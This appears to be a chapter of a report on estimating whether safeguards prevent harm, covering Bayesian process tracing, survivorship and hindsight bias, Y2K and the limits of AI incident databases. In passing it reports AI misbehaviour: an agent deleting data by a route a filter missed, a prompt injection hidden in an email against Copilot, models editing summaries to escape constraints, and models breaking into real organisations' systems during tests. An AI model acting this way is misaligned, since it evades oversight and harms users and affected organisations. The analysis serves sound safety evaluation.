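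Early versions treated some of these tests as pass or fail. Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, use probabilities instead, giving each clue a likelihood ratio as we did for an uneventful case. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Multiply the odds by, if found | Multiply the odds by, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
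| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

The claim is that the blocked command would have deleted live data. If earlier audits found this true of one blocked deletion in ten, the investigator starts by giving the claim a 10% probability.

Her hoop test is whether the account had permission to delete the table. If the claim is true, the records should almost certainly show this permission, but they also show it for half of all harmless blocked commands. Finding the permission therefore raises her confidence in the claim only from 10% to 18%. If the records showed no permission, her confidence would fall from 10% to 0.2%.

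She then finds a smoking gun. Half a minute before the block, the same agent had deleted a smaller table from the live database, using a command that the filter didn't cover. Suppose that, among accounts with permission to delete, such a deletion comes before 30% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the harmless ones. Her confidence rises from 18% to 87%. (She has to use figures for accounts with permission, because the earlier deletion also proves that this account had it, and she would otherwise count the same fact twice.)

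The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one blocked deletion in 1,000 would have destroyed live data, the same two clues would leave her estimate below 6%. The supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods* make the same point about literal smoking guns. Innocent people rarely hold one after a murder, but if nearly everyone under observation is innocent, most of those holding smoking guns will be innocent too.

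A missing trace can also be evidence, if we would expect to find it. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British education research centre, borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change. If we feel nothing, the pocket is almost certainly empty. Computer monitoring is often less thorough, so something may have gone wrong even if a monitor raised no alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

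Investigators can also hold on to a favourite explanation by adjusting it whenever a fact doesn't fit. Suppose the records show that the agent had no permission to delete the table, and the company replies that the agent would have given itself permission. This is possible, but it is a new claim that predicts new traces, such as earlier attempts to change permissions. The TASO briefing advises that the more an investigator changes a hypothesis, the more important it is to find and test new predictions.

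### Would something else have stopped it?

With software, engineers can sometimes test what would have happened without the filter. They can restore a copy of the system as it was at 14:02, turn off the filter and run the command. If the copy is accurate and the table disappears, the command would have deleted the real table without the filter.

They can also restart the agent many times from a slightly earlier point and see how often it issues the command, since it can behave differently each time. If the agent deletes the table in 60 out of 100 runs, the risk without the filter was about 60% in that exact situation. This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a reference class, but only if the agent behaves in the copy as it would in the real system.

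Even a perfect rerun leaves some questions open. If the company had backed up its data at midnight and the backup worked, the filter saved about fourteen hours of orders, not the whole table. Somebody would have to restore the backup to find out whether it worked. The agent might also have responded to the block by deleting the orders one at a time a few minutes later. An investigator who stopped reading the log at 14:02 would miss this displacement, in which a harm that a safeguard blocked then happens by another route.

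On Cartwright's account, something can be a cause even if something else would have produced the same result. The filter could therefore have caused the orders to survive even if the backup would have saved them all. One reviewer worried that this view would encourage people to spend effort on a cause when another was already in place. Cartwright replied that a redundant measure is still effective, though not cost-effective.

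This may be a good way to assign credit, but to decide whether to keep paying for the filter, the company needs to know how much worse things would have been without it. Proof that the filter worked is not evidence that the backup would have failed. In the 2019 addendum to his article, Collier draws on work by Sherry Zaks to warn that rival explanations need not exclude one another.

When the safeguard acts on a person, investigators cannot rerun the case without it. They cannot, for example, undo a police visit to see whether a would-be attacker would have lost his nerve anyway.

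Process tracing also can't estimate an intervention's net effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED. A careful investigation of one blocked command can't show how much useful work the filter prevented on other days.

### When a few cases are enough

A handful of cases can sometimes support a general conclusion if the effect is large and fast enough. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother covered the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose.

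To see why this is convincing, suppose the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 ten-second periods, and then moved in the ten seconds when the mother blew. If blowing made no difference, the chance of this coincidence would be about 1 in 720. Glasziou and colleagues also compare the success rates. There was one success in one period with the treatment and none in 720 without it. They count zero successes as half a success to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the ratio of the two rates 1,440.

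The paper makes the same calculation for a birthmark that stays unchanged for ten years and then fades within three months of laser treatment. That is one success in 3 months against half a success in 120 months, a ratio of 80. In a third example, 95% of patients had abnormal test results before an operation for acid reflux and 5% did afterwards, a ratio of about 20.

As a rough rule, Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above ten and the probability of getting such a result by chance is below 1%, though they admit that any threshold is a matter of judgement. They chose ten because simulations suggest that confounding would have to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio much larger than 5 to 10. Non-trial evidence badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but the ratios for those treatments were only about 2.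 Glasziou and colleagues say that the figure of 1,440 is probably too high, because people report successes more readily than failures. They later found a series of 19 children in which the technique worked for 15, and they consider that enough to recommend it without a trial.

Few safeguards come close to a ratio of ten. The excellent safeguard that cut the risk from 10% to 4% has a ratio of 2.5, and the police visit that cut it from 90% to 30% has a ratio of 3. Most safeguards also deal with harms that are hard to predict. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how predictable they are without treatment, from birthmarks to strokes, which may or may not happen. Crashes and attacks are much closer to the stroke end of that range.

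A single patient can sometimes serve as her own comparison. If a rash appears when she takes a drug, fades when she stops and returns when she starts again, coincidence is hard to believe. The same method can count against a suspected cause. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich described the first known case of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and doctors later listed pregnancy as a possible cause. But Vandenbroucke notes that in several later cases the anaemia did not improve when the pregnancy ended or return with the next one. There were also fewer cases than one would expect from the number of pregnancies since 1888, and he and his colleagues came to doubt the link.

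Stopping and restarting a safety measure can show its effect only if the effect appears quickly and wears off when the measure stops, and if little else changes in the meantime. A town could switch a speed camera off and on several times and measure how fast people drive past it. It couldn't test the camera's effect on deaths at that spot this way, because years might pass without one whether the camera was on or off.

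### The parachute argument

People who think a trial is unnecessary often point out that nobody needed one to show that parachutes work. Gordon Smith and Jill Pell made the best-known version of this argument in a joke article in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and invited the keenest advocates of trials to take part in one.

The argument is sound for parachutes. People who fall from a great height without one almost always die, people who use one almost always live, the result is clear within minutes, and we understand the physics. If 99% of people would die without a parachute and hardly anyone dies with one, the formula for the probability of necessity implies that the parachute saved the person's life in about 99% of safe landings.

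Critics accept all this but doubt that many other measures are like parachutes. In 2018, Michael Hayes and colleagues looked up medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Many had been tested in trials, and only a minority of those had clearly shown a benefit. Anyone who compares a safeguard to a parachute therefore needs evidence, not just an appeal to common sense, that harm is nearly certain without it and rare with it.

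Another satirical paper, from 2018, shows by contrast how a randomised trial can mislead. Robert Yeh and colleagues ran a trial in which volunteers jumped from aircraft wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The parachutes made no difference to deaths or serious injuries because the aircraft were parked on the ground and none of the volunteers were in danger. A real trial can mislead in the same way if doctors keep their sickest patients out of it because they already believe in the treatment.

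### Proving that something can happen

One reliable case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Ezell and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, in which security testers hid instructions in an email and used them to extract a user's private information. They also mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system so badly that the computer stopped working.

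We can't estimate how often such failures happen from these events without a denominator, such as the number of emails Copilot had handled safely. An investigator could explain every step of the failure and still not know whether it happens once in a hundred uses or once in ten million.

Cartwright similarly argues that proving a treatment worked for one person is no evidence, by itself, that it would work for anybody else. She adds that trial results, too, apply only to the people who took part. In a good trial in Tennessee, smaller classes helped pupils learn, but when California cut class sizes in a hurry, results did not improve across the state. In Cartwright's simplified account, California lacked the trained teachers and spare classrooms that Tennessee had. She argues that close study of California beforehand could have revealed the problem.

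A single failure can be evidence of how often failures happen if we know how many attempts there were. Suppose a company says that its filter misses one in a million dangerous requests. A tester picks ten dangerous requests at random, and the filter misses one. If the company were right, the chance of at least one miss in ten tries would be about 1 in 100,000, so its figure is almost certainly wrong. If the tester had instead tried ten million requests and published only the one that got through, that failure would not be evidence against the company's figure.

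## Which cases get reported, and how hindsight distorts them

If a tester runs ten million requests and publishes only the one that got past the filter, readers never see the other 9,999,999. Most publicly reported cases have been selected in a similar way, usually without anyone meaning to mislead. Someone has to survive the event, or at least find out about it, and someone has to think it worth publishing. The rest of us then learn the outcome along with the case, and knowing the outcome changes our view of how likely it was.

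### Wald's missing aircraft

Survivorship bias arises when we observe only those who came through an event. The best-known example comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers came home with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so officers planned to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes with damaged engines had not come home.

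Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the confrontation with the officers. Wald left eight technical memoranda, written around 1943. His colleague W. Allen Wallis did recall, nearly forty years later, that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits. Casselman says that Wald offered no advice on what to do, which is almost right, but Wald does mention in the last memorandum that its results could guide the placing of armour.

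The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), show how to estimate what happened to the planes that nobody could inspect. The examples use invented data. In one, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return: 240 without damage, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, so the enemy hit 160 planes in all. He also assumes that a hit is no more dangerous to a plane that has already taken others.

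If a plane survives each hit with probability q, then the 68 planes that returned with one hit are the survivors of 68/q planes, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of 29/q², and so on. These totals have to add up to 160, which makes q about 85%.

Wald then compares where the returning planes were hit with where hits would be expected if they landed in proportion to surface area. Engines make up 26.9% of the area but have 19.3% of the hits. Multiplying 85% by 19.3/26.9 gives a 61% chance of surviving a hit to an engine.

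| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 98% |

The popular version of Wald's story leaves out that the holes in returning planes were not enough to show where planes were most vulnerable. Suppose every hit on the returning planes is in the front half. This could mean that every hit to the back half is fatal, or that the enemy never hits the back half. Wald points out that the survivors look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs separate evidence of where shots land. He suggests using what is known about the spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording the hits.

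Another of Wald's examples sorts 399 hits by the part of the plane and the type of ammunition. The two rarest combinations, with seven hits each, are also the two deadliest. A cannon shell in an engine has a 53% chance of bringing the plane down, and a machine-gun bullet in the forward fuselage, where the pilots sit, has a 19% chance. Military analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

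### Who is left to testify

Cicero tells of Diagoras, a Greek unbeliever whose friend showed him the many paintings that sailors had given to a temple after praying in a storm and reaching port. Diagoras replied that the sailors who drowned had left no paintings.

People give the same kind of testimony about safeguards. Suppose that avalanches catch 100 skiers who carry an inflatable airbag, and that the airbag is useless, so 20 die, as they would have without it. The 80 survivors may all sincerely tell their friends that the airbag saved them. There would still be 70 grateful survivors if the airbag made things worse and 30 died, and 90 if it worked well and only 10 died. Someone who hears a few dozen of these stories can't tell whether the airbag helped, did harm or made no difference.

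The people whom a safeguard really saves may be silent too. If a police visit stops a shooting, the people who would have died go to work as usual and never learn of it. So the most willing witnesses are often people who were never in much danger, like many of the women who credit a mammogram with saving their lives. (The extreme case is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to write its history.)

### How many success stories would a useless safeguard produce?

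Suppose a chatbot shows a warning that has no effect on anyone. Once in 10,000 uses, the result looks like a rescue by luck, because a user sees the warning and the next day abandons a plan he was about to drop anyway. After 100,000 uses, the company can expect about ten such stories. The probability of at least one is 63% after 10,000 uses and 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or 99.995%, after 100,000.

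Suppose a warning that works produces convincing successes three times as often as one that doesn't. If we picked one use at random and it was a convincing success, the likelihood ratio would be 3, which is useful evidence that the warning works. But if the company searches all 100,000 uses for a story, it is almost certain to find one whether or not the warning works. The ratio is then about 1.00005, so the story should leave our opinion practically unchanged.

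A more striking story isn't much better evidence that a safeguard works, because the best of 100,000 cases will usually be more striking than the best of 100, even if the safeguard is useless. A full count of successes can be much stronger evidence. If a useless warning would produce ten convincing successes on average and this one produced 30, the count favours the working warning by more than 400,000 to one. But estimating the figure of ten usually takes a comparison group.

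OpenAI linked to two news stories in support of more than 200 referrals. Even a referral that prevents no harm could end in something that reads like a foiled plot, perhaps because officers find a gun that the user would never have fired. If each such referral has a 2% chance of ending that way, 200 of them have a 91% chance of producing at least two such stories. The 2% is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI could make its cases far more informative by letting an outsider draw them at random, or by promising to describe the next fifty however they turn out.

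Journalists and lawyers select in the opposite direction, toward failures. A filter that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about ten times in 100,000. The worst of those failures may end up in a newspaper or a courtroom, but nobody sues over the uses in which the filter worked. If the Tumbler Ridge killings had not happened, the public would probably never have heard that OpenAI's staff had argued about reporting the suspect. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage, so they have the same bias, and they also apply their own selection criteria.

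The numbers of published successes and failures depend on how hard the publicists and the reporters looked, so the two biases don't necessarily cancel out. Ten published successes and ten published failures don't mean that a safeguard works half the time.

### Measures that follow a bad spell

Selection can also make a safeguard look effective even when nobody has hidden anything. People tend to introduce safeguards just after unusually bad periods, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

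If 1,000 road junctions are equally dangerous and each averages two serious crashes every three years, about 53 of them will have five or more in a given three-year period by chance alone. Those 53 will have about 286 crashes in total. Suppose the council then puts speed cameras at those junctions, and the cameras have no effect. Over the next three years, the junctions should still have only about 105 crashes, a fall of 63%, because their true average was two all along.

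Real junctions differ in how dangerous they are, so some of those with many crashes are worse than average and the fall would be smaller. To separate this fall from the effect of the cameras, the council could leave some equally bad junctions without cameras and see how far crashes fall there. If it can't, it could at least use the crash record from before the three years it used to choose the junctions.

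Regression to the mean also affects police referrals. A company is most likely to report a user after his most alarming message. Many people who are at their worst will be calmer a week later whatever anyone does, so a follow-up call that finds them calmer is weak evidence that the police visit helped. Similarly, when engineers tighten a filter after a terrible month, the next month will probably be better even if the change had no effect.

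### Judging a decision by how it ended

The formula for the probability of necessity requires p0, the risk of harm without the safeguard. Someone who already knows the outcome finds it hard to estimate this risk fairly.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect of hindsight in 1975. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. He did not tell one group the result. He told each of the other four groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so most of them believed something false.

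| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate when told that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each outcome seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to the students who thought it had happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they could not set it aside.

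Hindsight makes the warning signs before an attack look clearer than they were, and the safeguard that missed them look worse. It also makes the danger during a year without an attack look smaller than it was. A simple precaution is for reviewers to record how likely they think an attack is each time they consider a referral, so that nobody has to reconstruct the estimate later.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments on this effect. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the doctor's reasoning as better when the man lived than when he died, although they understood that they had all the relevant information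 the doctor had. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not matter.

In other experiments, students judged gambles for money and rated a choice more highly if the option the gambler had turned down would have gone badly. So even when people learn the counterfactual outcome, they may give a lucky decision too much credit.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the person who made it knew things we don't. OpenAI decided not to report either the Texas teenager or the Tumbler Ridge suspect. The second decision now looks far worse, and perhaps it was, if the suspect's messages were more alarming than the teenager's. But whether it was worse depends on what the staff knew when they decided.

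### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations handle risk, published experiments on how people learn from near misses. Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but in one the mission succeeded, in another a problem arose and only luck prevented a disaster, and in the third the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much more highly than after the failure.

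In another task, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive through weather that might wreck it or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were far more likely to drive, even though everyone had the same forecast and stated chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley think the earlier escapes made the risk feel smaller.

Foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many launches without doing serious harm, and NASA managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

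Surviving a hazard many times is some evidence that the hazard is small. But a near miss also shows that something went wrong, which can easily outweigh the evidence from survival. Suppose a machine's safety lock fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in ten, and we think both rates are equally likely. When the lock fails, the operator is hurt one time in 20, so the risk of injury is about 0.25% per use. We then see the lock fail without hurting anybody. A failure is a hundred times more likely at the higher rate, so we should now be almost sure that the lock fails once in ten uses, and our estimate of the risk should double to about 0.5%. An inspector who recorded only "no injuries" would have lowered her estimate slightly.

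### Was the year-2000 problem a waste of money?

If a safeguard works well enough, people may conclude that they never needed it. This is called the preparedness paradox. A low rate of harm with the safeguard in place could mean that it works very well or that there was little danger to begin with.

People still have this argument about the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies found and fixed such programs, at an estimated worldwide cost of about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

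In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin concludes, mainly by comparing countries, that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and with months to go its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries had serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

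The officials who ran the repairs interpreted the comparison differently. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) argued that late starters got the same work done for much less money. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Late starters could also learn from others which devices were worth checking. The center compared 50 countries, adjusting for how many automated systems each had, and spending still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a 159-fold difference. But if the price of a repair fell twentyfold or more, spending is a poor measure of how much repair work a country did.

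It is also doubtful that Italy lacked the safeguard. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that large companies in Italy and Spain took the problem seriously even though their governments said little about it. *Y2K Aftermath*, the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000), called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had underestimated how much work took place in the last two months of 1999 and how much multinational companies had prepared the countries where they operated.

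Quiggin answers some of these arguments. He calls the claim that other countries depended less on computers absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the old programs were the ones with two-digit years. In response to the argument that other countries learned from those that acted first, he asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, did not wait and do the same. This is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools and test the devices first.

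We also have no reliable count of Y2K failures. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, thought people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* (2000). Journalists had a reason to look for the failures that officials had a reason to hide. Still, nobody could have hidden a national power cut, so under-reporting could have concealed many small failures but not the catastrophe some had predicted.

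The small failures support both readings. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had date problems, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The presidential council in charge of the American effort noted that some people took this as a sign that the bug was everywhere, but thought it also showed that companies could fix most date problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin replies that, for the vast majority of systems, it would then have been enough to wait for failures and fix them.

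Scoop's *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand opinion column, cites major failures in The Gambia and argues that one example is enough to prove the problem existed. One example does prove that, but it can't show that hundreds of billions of dollars was the right amount to spend.

Direct testing was more informative than any of these comparisons. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment such as lifts and pumps to fail. The Senate Special Committee reports that tests in the last months of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. These tests show that the danger from the chips had been small, without our having to interpret how few failures occurred on New Year's Day. Companies could test other software in the same way, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and recording what broke. A pooled record of such tests would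 have settled much of the argument.

Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the costs and benefits of Y2K repairs in Australia or the United States. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that a congressional subcommittee concluded the federal government's $8 billion or more was not wasted because private companies had also spent heavily. But those companies could have overspent too. As Quiggin observes, a manager who argued for waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who argued for repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

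The Senate committee defends the spending by citing what experts were saying in 1998 and early 1999, which is a fair way to judge a decision. Quiggin replies that by the middle of 1999 the evidence already pointed the other way. By then many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun using the year 2000 in their accounts, and no critical system had failed. He made this case in print before the new year, so it can't have come from hindsight.

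Repairing the large financial and government systems that relied on dates was probably sensible, and even Quiggin would have made an exception for the few systems that had to run without interruption. The case for checking fax machines and microwave ovens was always much weaker. But hardly anyone changed sides after the New Year passed quietly. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that both camps had claimed victory at the time and still did.

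## What AI incident databases can say about safety measures

Several organisations keep pooled records for AI, mostly of failures, whereas nobody kept one of what broke when engineers set the clocks on unrepaired software forward to the year 2000. The AI records can help engineers design better safeguards, but they are much less useful for judging whether an existing safeguard works, even though people are tempted to use the growing totals that way.

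### How the databases find their cases

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, court filings and social media posts, usually about events they happened to read about, and human editors decide what belongs. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of all submissions.

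The OECD's monitor is far larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to an incident. It takes clusters of articles from a news service, and a language model sorts them. The monitor may list an event twice if two articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it also picks up general stories about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025 and found 85 matching entries. After they removed the duplicates and general stories, four individual cases remained.

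The AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and people curate it by hand. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and simple automation as well as AI.

A newer and more specialised catalogue covers AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the other databases. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Unlike most databases, the registry separates harm that really happened from weaknesses that somebody only demonstrated. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of those 285 involved a real victim. (The registry's creators work for a company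 that sells security products for agents.)

People readily treat AI incident databases as measurements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post on the AI Incident Database that said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline reported deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and called the source a study.

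### Six ways for a harm to go missing

Suppose a chatbot has a safeguard to stop it recommending doses of prescription drugs. The safeguard fails, and a man takes too much of his heart medicine and ends up in hospital. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters his case has to pass before it appears in a public database.

If a man takes an overdose on a chatbot's advice, the case can reach an incident database only if he becomes ill enough for somebody to notice. Somebody must then connect the overdose to the chatbot, though a doctor will probably suspect a misread label first. The connection also has to be recorded, and the record has to survive. If the hospital writes "accidental overdose" and the man deletes his chat history, no record of the chatbot's part remains.

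Even a well-recorded case can't enter a database until someone discloses it. The hospital has to protect the man's privacy, the company has little reason to publicise the failure, and the man may be embarrassed. If he does tell a reporter, a database may still miss the story, especially if it appears only in a local paper in Portuguese. The case also has to fall within the database's scope. If the man had phoned a poison helpline in time and come to no harm, the AI Incident Database could still list the case as a near miss, but the OECD monitor could list it only as a hazard.

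The shares of cases that pass each of these filters multiply. If half of all such cases passed each filter, 1 in 64 (1.6%) would reach the database. If that share rose to 60%, 4.7% would reach it, and the count would triple even if the number of overdoses stayed the same.

Some harms also pass the filters more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to get through easily, since it goes viral and the company has to comment. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices it.

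When a safeguard prevents harm, the case doesn't enter an incident database because there is no harm to detect. For example, a chatbot might decline to suggest a dose to a user, who then asks a pharmacist instead.

A safeguard that works can even raise the incident count. Suppose a company adds a monitor that cuts dangerous answers from 100 a month to 50 and raises the share staff notice from 10% to 30%. Known failures would rise from 10 a month to 15.

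### Why a count can double

The number of reports about a system in a database is the product of how much people use the system, how often that use causes harm, and what share of those harms people report. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 2% | 20 |
| Twice the use | 20 million | 100 | 2% | 40 |
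| Twice the danger | 10 million | 200 | 2% | 40 |
| Twice the reporting | 10 million | 100 | 4% | 40 |
| Much safer, but more use and reporting | 40 million | 25 | 4% | 40 |

In the last row, each use is four times safer than in the first year, and the count has doubled anyway.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to users who discuss self-harm, using public estimates of the number of users. They estimate that American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations that went wrong therefore grew by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

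This illustrates well why the denominator matters, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards improved. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad conversations by multiplying the total number of conversations by the rate of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests of its own models. Dividing by the total gives that rate back. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's own test result, averaged over each year and applied to every other company's chatbot. OpenAI also chose challenging conversations for the test, so both percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones.

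The incident database contributed almost nothing to this estimate. It had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of harms they described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general reports, one of which was about OpenAI's statistics on its users. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use is growing while the harm per conversation falls, and a 32% probability that the data are too uncertain to classify.

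### A check against mandatory reports

For self-driving cars, there is a way to test how well a news-based database tracks events. California requires every company that tests such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. (One of them, Sean McGregor, created the database, so this was not an attack by a rival.)

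Software assigned each month a phase from a scheme modelled on the phases of an epidemic, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". It did this once using the incident database and once using California's collision reports. The assigned phases matched in only 15.3% of months.

Some agreement would happen by luck. If two people each call nine months in ten "quiet", choosing the months at random, they will agree 82% of the time without knowing anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

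kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when two sources agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here, the sources agree 15.3% of the time and chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The phase according to the database is therefore almost useless for predicting the phase according to California.

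The result is a little less bad than it looks. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in their comparison, although the dates they give span only 74. In 46 of the 85, the database had no incidents, and the software assigned the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California had collisions every month and never received that label, so those 46 months could not match. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 would have given a kappa of only about 0.4. But the sources also agreed poorly in those 39 months, matching in 13 when about eight matches would be expected by chance.

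The database also includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas, which had a human supervising, so part of the disagreement comes from this difference in scope rather than from journalists overlooking collisions. Still, the plain monthly counts were barely related either, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most.

Abraham and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable reader can learn more from the database than the software did. From the reports alone, they identified the first Waymo incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023, and they think these events capture the most important shifts. But the same team had already analysed California's figures, so this was not a blind test. They also acknowledge that these events changed how many cars were on the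 road, whereas judging a safeguard requires knowing how dangerous each car was, which the events did not change.

### Searching everything instead of collecting stories

AI companies have better records of incidents than any outside database, but they can choose which incidents to publish. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will handle such cases. The company warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. One report mentions 27 instances of a model editing summaries to escape its normal constraints. Without the total number of summaries the model wrote, readers can't work out how often this happened.

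Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, but the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide what happens next. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* shows how much depends on such decisions. It reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it. OpenAI explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Leaving out cases that resemble earlier ones removes the repeated failures that someone estimating a frequency most needs to see, though it may be a reasonable rule for deciding what to publish.

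That summer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a model broke into real organisations' systems, or about 4 per 100,000.

The six runs count as three incidents, because four of them repeated the same test and attacked the same organisation. The incident rate is therefore about 2 per 100,000. With only three incidents, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

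Besides providing a denominator, a full search can find incidents that the affected organisations missed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, so their cases would have failed at the first filter and never appeared in a newspaper or database. A full search can also provide evidence that something did not happen, whereas a collection of stories may lack an example of a failure only because nobody sent one in.

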